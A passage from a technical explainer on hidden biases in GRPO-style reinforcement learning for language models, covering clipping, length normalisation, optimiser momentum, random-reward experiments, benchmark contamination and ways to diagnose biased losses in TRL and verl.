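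The exact gradient of the stated objective produces this preference, so it isn't a hidden objective bias, and removing a divisor from the loss won't eliminate it. A rule that multiplied the probability of every correct response by the same factor would also raise the pass rate, while keeping the two responses at 75% and 25% of the correct total. A designer who wants varied answers has to reward variety or use a different update rule.

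### Rare proofs in theorem proving

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured this preference in a model that writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, using groups of 32, and tested it on 200 others. GRPO clearly raised pass@k for k up to 16, but at large k the trained model did worse than the original.

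They then ranked the sampled proofs of each training theorem by their probability under the original model and counted how often training had made each correct proof more likely. Correct proofs that were already likely usually became more so, but the least likely ones almost never did.

Rare proofs matter most when a model gets many attempts. If a theorem's pass rate is 1/512, raising it by a fifth increases pass@512 from 63% to 70% but hardly changes pass@1. For a theorem with a pass rate of 1/2, the same relative increase adds 10 percentage points to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@512.

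He et al. suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely answers, because the GRPO objective itself doesn't favour them. Their argument assumes that training can raise each correct answer's probability independently until clipping stops it, so rare and common answers would gain by the same factor. But a single gradient step doesn't work this way. The results in the table above came from plain gradient steps with no special optimiser, and the likelier answer still gained more.

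To counter the preference, they changed the reward of a correct proof to

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G

where rank 1 is the most likely response in the group and rank G the least likely. In a group of 32, a correct proof earns about 0.76 if it is the most likely response and 1 if it is the least likely. Wrong proofs still earn 0, and the code still skips groups that were unanimous before the change.

With this reward, a correct proof can get a negative advantage, although He et al. say that correctness still decides whether training makes a proof more or less likely. If 31 of 32 proofs are correct, the mean reward is about 0.85, and the most likely correct proofs score below it. This may help explain why the number of different proofs fell early in training with this reward and later recovered, while it kept falling in the other runs.

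The new reward raised pass@k substantially at large k but lowered it slightly at k = 1 and 2. The next table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each method solved within 32 attempts during a single pass through the data.

| Method | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates on each batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three updates on each batch | 8,006 |
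| Reward for unlikely proofs, one update | 8,023 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs, two updates | 8,065 |

Repeated passes over a batch help because likely proofs reach the clipping limit first, so later passes reinforce the rarer ones. But each extra pass adds about 70 seconds per batch to the roughly 190 seconds needed for sampling, checking and the first pass.

All four modified runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as the plain GRPO run's. He and colleagues tested the stronger penalty alone and found that it stopped the decline at large k but did not substantially improve on the original model. The new reward and the extra updates therefore account for most of the improvement at large k.

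In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, their method reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the 200 held-out theorems, compared with 83.1% for the original model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark, it scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's version 51.2%. The training data differed, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the reward, but they suggest that a well-trained GRPO model can perform similarly without it.

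### Accuracy over many attempts

Pass@k is only indirectly related to the variety of a model's answers, although researchers often treat a fall in pass@k as a sign of lost variety. On a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the pass rate, so it depends only on p. A model that always gives the same correct proof has a perfect pass@k on that problem. If pass@k falls on a benchmark, the pass rate must have fallen on some of its problems.

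Suppose training raises the pass rate on one test problem from 30% to 60% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 30%, but average pass@64 falls from 86% to 53%. This can happen when training reduces the variety of the model's solutions. If training suppresses one solution method in favour of another that works equally well on the training problems, the model may also stop using the suppressed method on a test problem where nothing else works, because prompts share parameters.

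Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. It can't replace pass@k here because, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, it doesn't directly measure whether repeated sampling will find a correct answer.

The size of the loss varies greatly between models. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on MATH with groups of eight. The table gives the models' average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

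| Model | Before training | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

GRPO lowered Llama's pass@64 on all five benchmarks, including a drop from 21.5% to 6.7% on AIME 2025. For the Qwen models, average pass@64 rose slightly, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower after GRPO than before on three of the five benchmarks. As reward rose during training, the smaller Qwen model's sampled responses became increasingly alike.

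Park and colleagues' method, ReCo, gives less weight to responses that the model is likely to produce again. In theory, it divides each response's contribution by the expected number of copies in the group, G × π(o). Because the probability of a whole response shrinks rapidly with length, in practice they use the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which makes the correction much milder. A response with a mean token probability of 0.7 gets only 1.29 times the weight of one at 0.9. If both responses were 100 tokens long, the full formula would give the first about 80 billion times the weight of the second. ReCo also changes the importance ratio so that tokens the model is already almost certain to produce get smaller updates. The table compares only the full method with GRPO, so it doesn't show which change helped.

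*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* addresses the same problem with a penalty that shifts advantage from common correct responses to rare ones without changing the total. Across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it improved pass@64 on AIME 2024 by up to 10 percentage points and kept pass@1 competitive. Both methods change the objective on purpose, and their results suggest that doing so can recover much of the lost coverage with little reduction in single-attempt accuracy.

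### When penalties reach correct answers

A wrong response may contain many correct steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model counting the odd primes below 30. The wrong response lists the primes correctly, then leaves out 29 and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this response, including the correct list. Because similar passages use many of the same parameters, the penalty can also lower the probability of correct responses that contain a similar list.

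To measure this, the researchers sampled eight responses to each question, applied a single GRPO update, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct responses. They restored the original model before the next question. On some questions, the log-probability of the correct responses rose very little, and with a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, many correct responses became less likely. When the researchers removed the penalties on wrong responses, the log-probability of correct ones generally rose much more.

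However, removing all the penalties isn't a good solution. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, doing so reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%, and some correct responses gained less probability than with ordinary GRPO.

In their analysis, penalizing a token in a wrong response does the most damage to correct responses when the model's internal state and prediction errors at that token resemble those within a correct response. Their proposed fix, NTHR, scores each token of a wrong response by this combined similarity and reduces the penalty on tokens above a threshold. In the single-update tests, NTHR raised the gains of correct responses more than sparing the same number of random tokens did.

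In full training runs, NTHR improved average accuracy for all five combinations of model and data tested, by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The smallest gain comes mostly from solving one more AIME problem.

The single-update test also can't separate a systematic effect from chance. The penalty on a correct step in one wrong response may cancel against rewards for the same step in other groups. The ordinary policy gradient also penalises whole wrong responses, but its expected direction still raises the pass rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) similarly proves, under its assumptions, that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely on average. Individual correct responses can still become less likely when the average rises.

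The problem looks more serious in agents that use search engines. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) followed Qwen2.5 models as they learned to answer questions by searching. Between steps 60 and 120 of one run, the reward kept rising while correct responses became steadily less likely. After about step 120, their probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

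By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. If the queries were worded identically, the pushes on them would combine into one step score, as in Sullivan and Koller's theorem. Queries worded differently get separate pushes, so a good query in a wrong response gets the full penalty.

Deng, Li and colleagues propose LLDS, an extra loss term that applies only when a search query or answer has become less likely, and only to the tokens responsible. Compared with GRPO, it stabilised training and improved results on seven question-answering benchmarks by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of this gain may come from avoiding the collapse. The term also limits how far the model can drift between updates, so its success doesn't prove that penalties on correct steps caused the collapse.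 A run that exempted only the correct searches in wrong responses from the penalty would test that explanation more directly.

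## Clipping, repeated updates and the optimiser

The length divisor and σ affect every update, including the first one after sampling. Clipping has an effect only when training reuses responses from a model that has since changed. It then lets the probabilities of likely tokens increase by more than those of unlikely ones, and AdamW's momentum can carry the model past the limits that clipping sets.

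### When clipping takes effect

Every importance ratio is 1 at the first update after sampling, so a run with one update per round never clips anything. *DAPO*'s run made 16 updates per round, each on 512 responses, so the model had already changed 15 times before the update on the last 512.

Once a token's ratio has passed one of the usual limits, 0.8 and 1.2, the sign of the advantage decides whether its gradient survives.

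| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Negative | Removed | Kept | Kept |

Beyond the clipping limits, the only remaining gradients push the probability ratio back towards 1. A token whose probability has risen by more than 20% contributes a gradient only if its advantage is negative, and one whose probability has fallen by more than 20% does so only if its advantage is positive.

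### Likely tokens have more room

The limits multiply a token's old probability, so the room for change depends on where the token started.

| Probability at sampling | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02, which no probability can reach |

If all three tokens belong to correct responses, clipping removes the incentive to raise the first token's probability above 0.024 and the second's above 0.60. It never does so for the third, or for any token that starts above 1/1.2 (about 0.83), because a probability cannot exceed 1.

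The clipping limits reset with each round of sampling, so a rare token can still become common. If every round multiplies its probability by the upper limit, a token that starts at 0.02 needs 18 rounds to pass 0.50 with a limit of 1.2, and 14 with DAPO's limit of 1.28.

### What clipping does to random rewards

Random rewards separate the effect of clipping from the effect of the reward. Suppose each response receives a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Positive and negative advantages are then equally likely for every response, so the expected update without clipping is zero, whatever the model's pass rate. Any consistent change in the model must come from the loss or the optimiser.

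Clipping breaks this balance. It removes the positive advantages of tokens above their upper limit, which pushes them down on average, and the negative advantages of tokens below their lower limit, which pushes them up on average. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this to a token with probability 0.85. Its upper limit is above 1, so the token can't pass it and clipping can only push the token up. They conclude that random rewards keep strengthening tokens that are already likely, while a token at 0.5 stays between 0.4 and 0.6.

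The argument leaves out the other tokens at the same position. Suppose there are only two, with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 at sampling. The rare token's limits are 0.12 and 0.18, so it reaches the lower limit when the likely token rises to 0.88 and the upper limit when the likely token falls to 0.82.

| Likely token now | Rare token now | Expected push on the likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.88 | Below 0.12, under its lower limit | Down |
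| 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.12 to 0.18 | None |
| Below 0.82 | Above 0.18, over its upper limit | Up |

Clipping lowers the likely token's probability by limiting how far the competing token's probability can fall. Under random rewards, its main effect is to keep the model close to the one that sampled the data.

However, the upward push begins after a smaller change in the likely token's log-odds (a fall of 0.22) than the downward push (a rise of 0.26). At the point where each begins, the upward push is also 1.4 times as strong as the downward one. If random updates move the log-odds equally in both directions, clipping therefore favours the likely token on balance in this example, but less than the single-token argument suggests.

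### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using a coin toss to decide each reward. After 300 steps, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only responses that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points.

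The gains depended heavily on the model and also on the test. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed level or got worse with uninformative rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, the faulty and approximate rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards were clearly better.

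### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues' own explanation starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code when answering maths problems. Before training, 65.0% of its responses to MATH-500 contained code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it wrote code and much lower when it didn't. With random rewards, the share of responses containing code eventually rose to 95.6%.

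A separate test shows that the habit affects accuracy. Making the untrained model begin every response with a sentence announcing that it would use Python raised its score by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Strengthening a model's habits therefore helps only if the habits are good, which could explain why the gains were so uneven across model families.

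To test whether clipping strengthens the model's habit of writing code, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, enlarged the batch for each update to include all the sampled responses, or sampled fewer responses per round. The last two changes leave one update per round, so every ratio stays at 1 and nothing is clipped. The run with clipping became more accurate and wrote more code, while the runs without it didn't show this pattern over 650 steps. With other random seeds, some unclipped runs improved and others got worse, by chance.

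This is good evidence that clipping gives the changes a consistent direction, though a run can still improve by chance without clipping. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but the February 2026 revision attributes the gains to clipping bias.

### Test problems in the training data

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems before. They showed the models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a newer set.

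Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with true rewards, but with random rewards training was unstable and gave no reliable gain. Their explanation also relies on clipping. They infer that it makes likely tokens more likely and that, on MATH-500, those tokens lead to remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

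The completion test leaves little doubt that the model had seen many of the problems. The arithmetic test is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains, because the new problems are also of a different kind. They require up to ten exact calculations in a row, and a habit that helps with competition mathematics may not help with those. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar benchmark problems after the numbers in them were changed, which remembered answers alone can't explain.

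Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that frames each question, substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy. The untrained model scored about as well as the trained one when it was run without the template and always chose the most likely token. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat ordinary prompting with worked examples, which requires no training, before anyone claims that its reasoning has improved.

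### Do stronger models gain anyway?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both explanations. They derive an upper bound on the clipping correction and conclude that it is too small for the model to learn anything useful from it. They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, so contamination of Qwen's training data can't fully explain the gains.

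Their alternative is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of eight, a coin toss rewards an average of 2.8 wrong responses if the pass rate is 30%, but only 0.4 if it is 90%. This could explain why strong models lose less, but it doesn't explain an average gain. Random rewards also penalise correct responses, an average of 3.6 at a pass rate of 90%, and the expected update without clipping is still zero, as Shao and colleagues also note for centred rewards.

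The evidence is also mixed on whether random rewards help at all. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards don't consistently improve reasoning and can make it worse.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the role of the starting model more directly. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, and the researchers then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. The test problems were synthetic, so neither checkpoint could have memorised them. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

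| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference. But luck strongly affects the averages. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, over 90% of the total gain across all 16 runs, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The fourth row is stronger evidence because its average gain is still nearly 12 points without its best run.

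In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training on nonsense questions can't teach the answers to real ones, so the instruction probably brought out abilities the model already had.

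These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Clipping can favour likely behaviour, and the starting model determines whether that behaviour is useful. Familiar test problems and a poor starting prompt can make the improvement look larger than it is. It is not known how much each factor contributed to Qwen's 21.4-point improvement. Comparing many runs with and without clipping, on new problems and with a well-prompted baseline, would give a clearer answer.

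### Clipping and the variety of responses

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-low increases entropy and clip-high decreases entropy* that the lower clipping limit raises the entropy of the model's probabilities and the upper limit reduces it. Fontana and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that clipping in PPO and GRPO changes entropy systematically.

The two-token example shows a mechanism that would produce both effects. When the rare token rises above 0.18, the upper limit removes its rewards and leaves its penalties, so probability returns to the likely token and entropy falls. When the rare token drops below 0.12, the lower limit removes its penalties and leaves its rewards, so entropy rises. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the upper limit takes effect sooner and more strongly, so entropy falls on balance. Chen and colleagues also found that clipping reduces entropy under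 random rewards. They add that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy.

A designer can control variety by adjusting the clipping limits. Shao and colleagues credit the DAPO team with the finding that clipping reduces exploration even when rewards are correct. DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 lets the rare token rise to 0.192. The likely token's log-odds must then fall by 0.30 to reach the upper limit, but rise by only 0.26 to reach the lower one. Moving the lower limit closer to 1 would also help preserve variety, because it would protect rare tokens sooner.

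Falling entropy in an ordinary run doesn't prove that clipping is responsible. Chen and colleagues discuss an estimate by Cui and colleagues (2025) in which the change in entropy after one unclipped update is roughly

−Cov( log π(o | q), A )

If likely responses are correct more often than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls even without clipping. With random rewards the covariance is zero, so the estimate predicts no change in entropy. Chen and colleagues still observed a fall, which they attribute to clipping.

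### Momentum carries the model past the limit

Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, but AdamW moves the parameters according to a running average of past gradients. Fontana and colleagues show that this average can keep pushing a token in the same direction after clipping takes effect.

With typical settings, each update changes AdamW's two averages to

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

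where g is the current gradient. The step is proportional to m/√v, leaving aside the small constant in the denominator. If clipping makes g zero, m shrinks to 0.9 of its value and √v to √0.95 of its value. The next step is therefore

0.9/√0.95 ≈ 0.923

times as large as the previous one, and the same factor applies at every later update. The fifth step after clipping is still 67% of the last step before it. If the updates continued indefinitely, the remaining steps would add up to about 12 full ones.

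Suppose a token in a correct response had a probability of 0.50 at sampling, so clipping removes its gradient once its probability exceeds 0.60. Suppose also that AdamW's moving averages have settled and a full step raises the token's log-odds by 0.1.

| Update | Gradient | Rise in log-odds | Probability afterwards | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Active | 0.100 | 0.599 | 1.197 |
| 5 | Active | 0.100 | 0.622 | 1.245 |
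| 6 | Zero | 0.092 | 0.644 | 1.288 |
| 7 | Zero | 0.085 | 0.663 | 1.326 |
| 8 | Zero | 0.079 | 0.681 | 1.361 |
| 9 | Zero | 0.073 | 0.696 | 1.392 |
| 10 | Zero | 0.067 | 0.710 | 1.420 |

Without momentum, the token's probability would stop at 0.622, slightly past the limit, because clipping can't shorten the step that crosses it. With momentum, the probability reaches 0.710 by the tenth update, and the ratio has risen by 42% instead of the intended 20%.

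The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the entire gradient disappears. In a real batch, clipping affects only some of the tokens, and the rest keep changing the parameters that all the tokens share. Those changes could move a clipped token further past its limit even without momentum, or bring it back. Fontana and colleagues say that the model can't correct itself until the next round of sampling. This is true of the clipped token's own gradient, but a wrong response with the same token in the same context can still lower that token's probability. They report no measurements of the overshoot, so its size in practice is unknown.

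The problem disappears with one update per batch. Momentum still carries earlier gradients into the next update, but the new responses come from the current model. Their ratios all start at 1, so clipping doesn't remove their gradient, which can oppose the earlier movement if it went too far.

Fontana and colleagues point out that GRPO-style methods converge with one update per batch, and suggest that clipping may be unnecessary. The evidence comes only from runs in which clipping had no effect. At least one result suggests clipping can help when rewards contain errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri in which randomly flipped rewards reduced accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points in runs without clipping. In a short follow-up test, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of the baseline trained on noisy rewards by about 6 points.

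### GSPO's ratio and response length

Reused responses also need a correction because the current model would produce them more or less often than the old one did. For a whole response, the exact correction is the product of its token ratios:

W = π(o | q) / π_old(o | q) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_|o|

If a response is now half as likely as when the old model sampled it, W is 0.5 and the response should count half as much. GSPO instead uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, W^(1/|o|), where |o| is the number of tokens in the response. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026) point out in *ReSPO* that this makes the correction depend on response length. When W is 0.5, GSPO's ratio is 0.933 for a 10-token response and 0.9993 for a 1,000-token response.

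Long responses have the most distorted weights, because small changes in probability accumulate over their tokens. If every token has become 0.1% less likely, a response of 100 tokens has a W of 0.905 and one of 4,000 tokens has a W of 0.018. GSPO's ratio is 0.999 for both, so the short response gets 1.1 times its correct weight and the long one gets about 55 times. If the tokens had become more likely instead, GSPO would give the long response far too little weight.

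GSPO gives up this accuracy to reduce noise. Without the exponent, a few long responses with enormous values of W could dominate an update.

Random drift in the token ratios also makes GSPO clip short responses more often than long ones. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the upper clipping limit is 1.002. The average logarithm over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.005, so about 34% of correct responses of that length exceed the limit and lose their gradient. For correct responses of 2,500 tokens, the standard deviation is 0.001 and only about 2% exceed it.

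With one update per round, W is 1 for every response, so the exponent doesn't change the ratio. GSPO's gradient still contains the factor 1/|o|, so that length preference remains even without old data.

Chen, Ban and Hsieh's ReSPO replaces clipping with a smooth function of W. It gives a correct response whose probability has fallen almost to zero a weight of 1.36, whereas the exact correction would give it a weight close to zero. This is meant to recover good responses that the model is losing. For wrong responses, the weight falls towards zero when W is either very small or very large.

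They compared the methods on two Qwen3 base models, using 8, 16 or 32 updates per round and keeping the total number of updates the same. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Updates per round | GSPO, 1.7B model | ReSPO, 1.7B model | GSPO, 30B model | ReSPO, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 16 | 30.2 | 34.3 | 48.6 | 52.5 |
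| 32 | 29.0 | 34.5 | 46.2 | 51.2 |

On the larger model, GSPO got worse as training reused older responses, and ReSPO's advantage appeared only with 16 or more updates per round, as expected if old data were the problem. On the smaller model, ReSPO led by 4 to 5.5 points at every setting, so part of its advantage there may have another source. ReSPO also removes clipping and the factor 1/|o|, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the new treatment of W.

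## How to find a hidden preference in a training run

In group-based reinforcement learning, the loss that training software reports at every step is almost unrelated to the quality of the answers, so a falling loss is not a sign of improvement, unlike in most machine learning. A developer who suspects a hidden preference has to look at how the loss weights individual responses and how the responses change.

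### What the loss value measures

At the first update after sampling, every importance ratio is 1. With the length divisor, the tokens of a response then contribute its advantage, averaged over its own length, which is just the advantage:

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × |oᵢ| × Aᵢ = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ = 0

As Fontana and colleagues point out, the reward part of the loss is therefore exactly zero, however good the model is. The gradient isn't zero, because it multiplies each advantage by a different direction, ∇log π, before summing the results. If the run has a KL penalty, the logged loss consists only of that penalty. It starts at zero, when the model is identical to the reference, and grows as training moves the model away, so a successful run can show a rising loss.

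With a constant divisor, the value depends on length. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, and the loss divides by 1,000 tokens and not by σ, as in Dr. GRPO. If the correct responses have 200 tokens and the wrong ones 400, the loss is

−(2 × 0.75 × 200 − 6 × 0.25 × 400) / (8 × 1,000) = +0.0375

If the correct responses have 400 tokens and the wrong ones 200, it is −0.0375. The pass rate is 25% in both cases.

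The loss doesn't become more useful after further updates on the same responses. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group earned a reward, so their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1. After a few updates, the average ratio is 1.05 for the rewarded responses and 0.98 for the others. With the length divisor, the loss has fallen from zero to −0.035. It would fall in the same way if a coin toss had decided each reward, because the updates make the rewarded responses more likely regardless of why they were rewarded.

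The average reward on fresh responses to a fixed set of prompts is a better measure of progress, but it can't reveal a preference between equally rewarded answers. The following checks for such a preference are listed roughly from least to most effort.

### Reading the code

To find a hidden preference, it helps to write down the factor that multiplies a token's ∇log π. In an unbiased loss, this factor is the reward minus the group mean, times a constant. Any other term that varies between responses, such as 1/|o|, or between prompts, such as 1/σ, may introduce bias.

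The table gives the defaults of two widely used libraries in mid-2026.

| Setting | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Token averaging | One average over many responses (`loss_type="dapo"`) | One average over many responses (`loss_agg_mode="token-mean"`) |
| Division by σ | Yes, within each group | Yes, within each group |
| KL penalty | None (β = 0) | Has its own switch (`use_kl_loss`) |
| Updates per round of sampling | One | Depends on the batch settings |
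| Changes needed for Dr. GRPO | `loss_type="dr_grpo"`, `scale_rewards=False` | `loss_agg_mode="seq-mean-token-sum-norm"`, `use_kl_loss=False`, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for TRL's GRPO code, explains that the library leaves out the length divisor because of the bias that Liu and colleagues identified. Liu and colleagues' 2025 list of libraries with the divisor covered PPO losses, so it doesn't show which libraries use the divisor by default for GRPO today. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* gives the library's settings for Dr. GRPO. With default settings, neither TRL nor verl divides a response's loss by that response's length, but both still give extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts.

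Some details are visible only in the code. In verl, σ is the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. For groups of eight, this makes every advantage 6.5% smaller, which is harmless because the factor is the same for every group of that size. If a filter leaves only one response in a group, the code sets the mean to 0 and σ to 1, so that response's advantage is its raw reward.

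A response's weight also depends on which tokens are averaged together. The formula on Hugging Face's page divides by the number of tokens in one group, while Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the manual, describes the same default as an average over the batch. Only the group average gives more weight to prompts with short responses. If training uses several GPUs, and each one holds a single response and averages over its own tokens before the results are combined, each response's loss is again divided by its length. Swift's *Loss Types*, the manual of another library, rules this out for its DAPO-style losses by specifying a total over all processes.

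Knowing a method's name is no substitute for this reading, because the same name can refer to different calculations. In AReaL, the training system described in inclusionAI's *grpo series*, the settings named GRPO subtract the mean of the whole batch and divide by the batch's standard deviation. This removes the difference in weight between easy and hard prompts. It also lets groups whose responses all receive the same reward contribute to the update, since that reward can differ from the batch mean. The manual describes these settings as reflecting the original formulation in *DeepSeekMath*, but *DeepSeekMath* normalises within each group.

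The GSPO recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets `loss_type="grpo"`, which averages over each response separately. This keeps the length preference in GSPO's gradient. TRL's default setting would cancel that preference, as LUSPO does.

### Weights on saved responses

Code can behave differently from its description, so the next check runs the code on real data. The developer saves a batch of fresh responses with their lengths and rewards, then divides the weight that each response's tokens receive in the loss by that response's reward minus the group's mean reward. If the loss is unbiased, the result is the same for every response to every prompt.

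The table shows the result for groups of eight, relative to a 200-token response in an evenly split group.

| Response | GRPO | Batch-wide token average, with σ | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 4 of 8 correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens, 4 of 8 correct | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 tokens, 1 of 8 correct | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens, 1 of 8 correct | 0.30 | 1.51 | 1 |

Plotting these numbers against length within each prompt reveals the length divisor, and plotting them against pass rate reveals the division by σ. The plot against length needs several groups per prompt, because a loss that divides by the group's total tokens gives every response in a group the same weight. The preference then appears only when a prompt has one group with long responses and another with short ones.

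The pass rates should come from a separate set of responses. A prompt with one correct response in a group of eight often has a true pass rate above one in eight, so sorting prompts by the same groups that produced the weights would overstate how many are hard.

For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick recommend using σ, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, as a diagnostic, since it can be computed from the saved group without knowing the true pass rate. The update factor for each group is σ if the training run divides by σ, and σ² if it doesn't. Adding up these factors for the groups at each pass rate estimates how much of the training signal goes to each level of difficulty, provided that correct and wrong responses differ by about the same amount on every prompt. They have published scripts for these calculations.

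A more expensive version compares whole gradients, which doesn't need that assumption:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss on the saved responses, without the KL penalty and before the optimiser processes it.
2. Compute the plain policy gradient on the same responses, using the reward minus the group mean and equal token weights.
3. Multiply the loss gradient by a constant that brings it to the size of the plain one, and subtract the plain one.
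4. Repeat this on an independent set of responses with the same constant, and take the inner product of the two differences.

If the differences are only noise, the inner product averages zero. If the loss has a systematic preference, the inner product averages the squared size of that preference. A result that stays positive over several repetitions is therefore evidence of bias.

A small angle between the two gradients doesn't rule out a hidden preference, because a small bias in direction can have a large effect over time. In the earlier example with a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong one, the short answer came to dominate the long one even though the cosine of the angle between the biased update and the true gradient was 0.987, where 1 means the same direction.

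Even newly sampled responses may not come from exactly the model being trained. Many systems generate text with a fast inference program such as vLLM and compute gradients with different software, which gives tokens slightly different probabilities. Hugging Face warns that this biases the gradient, and its TRL library corrects for it by default, multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities within set limits. Comparing the two probabilities on the saved responses shows how large the mismatch is.

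### Logs to keep during the run

Average response length can stay level while correct responses get shorter and wrong ones get longer, so the developer should log the two lengths separately. TRL reports the mean, minimum and maximum length, but none of the metrics in its manual separates correct from wrong responses, so the developer has to add one that does.

Nohara and colleagues subtract the mean length of wrong responses from that of correct ones, then divide by the overall mean length. The result became strongly negative in their unstable run with per-response averaging.

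This number can mislead when it is computed over all prompts together. Suppose an easy prompt has a pass rate of 0.9 and every response to it has 500 tokens, while a hard prompt has a pass rate of 0.1 and every response has 1,500. Correct responses average 600 tokens and wrong ones 1,400, which gives −0.8, although length has nothing to do with correctness on either prompt. If the pass rate on the easy prompt then rises to 1, the average falls to 591 tokens for correct responses and rises to 1,500 for wrong ones. This looks like the effect of the length divisor, but the response lengths on each prompt are the same as before. Computing the gap within each prompt and then averaging over a fixed set of prompts avoids the problem.

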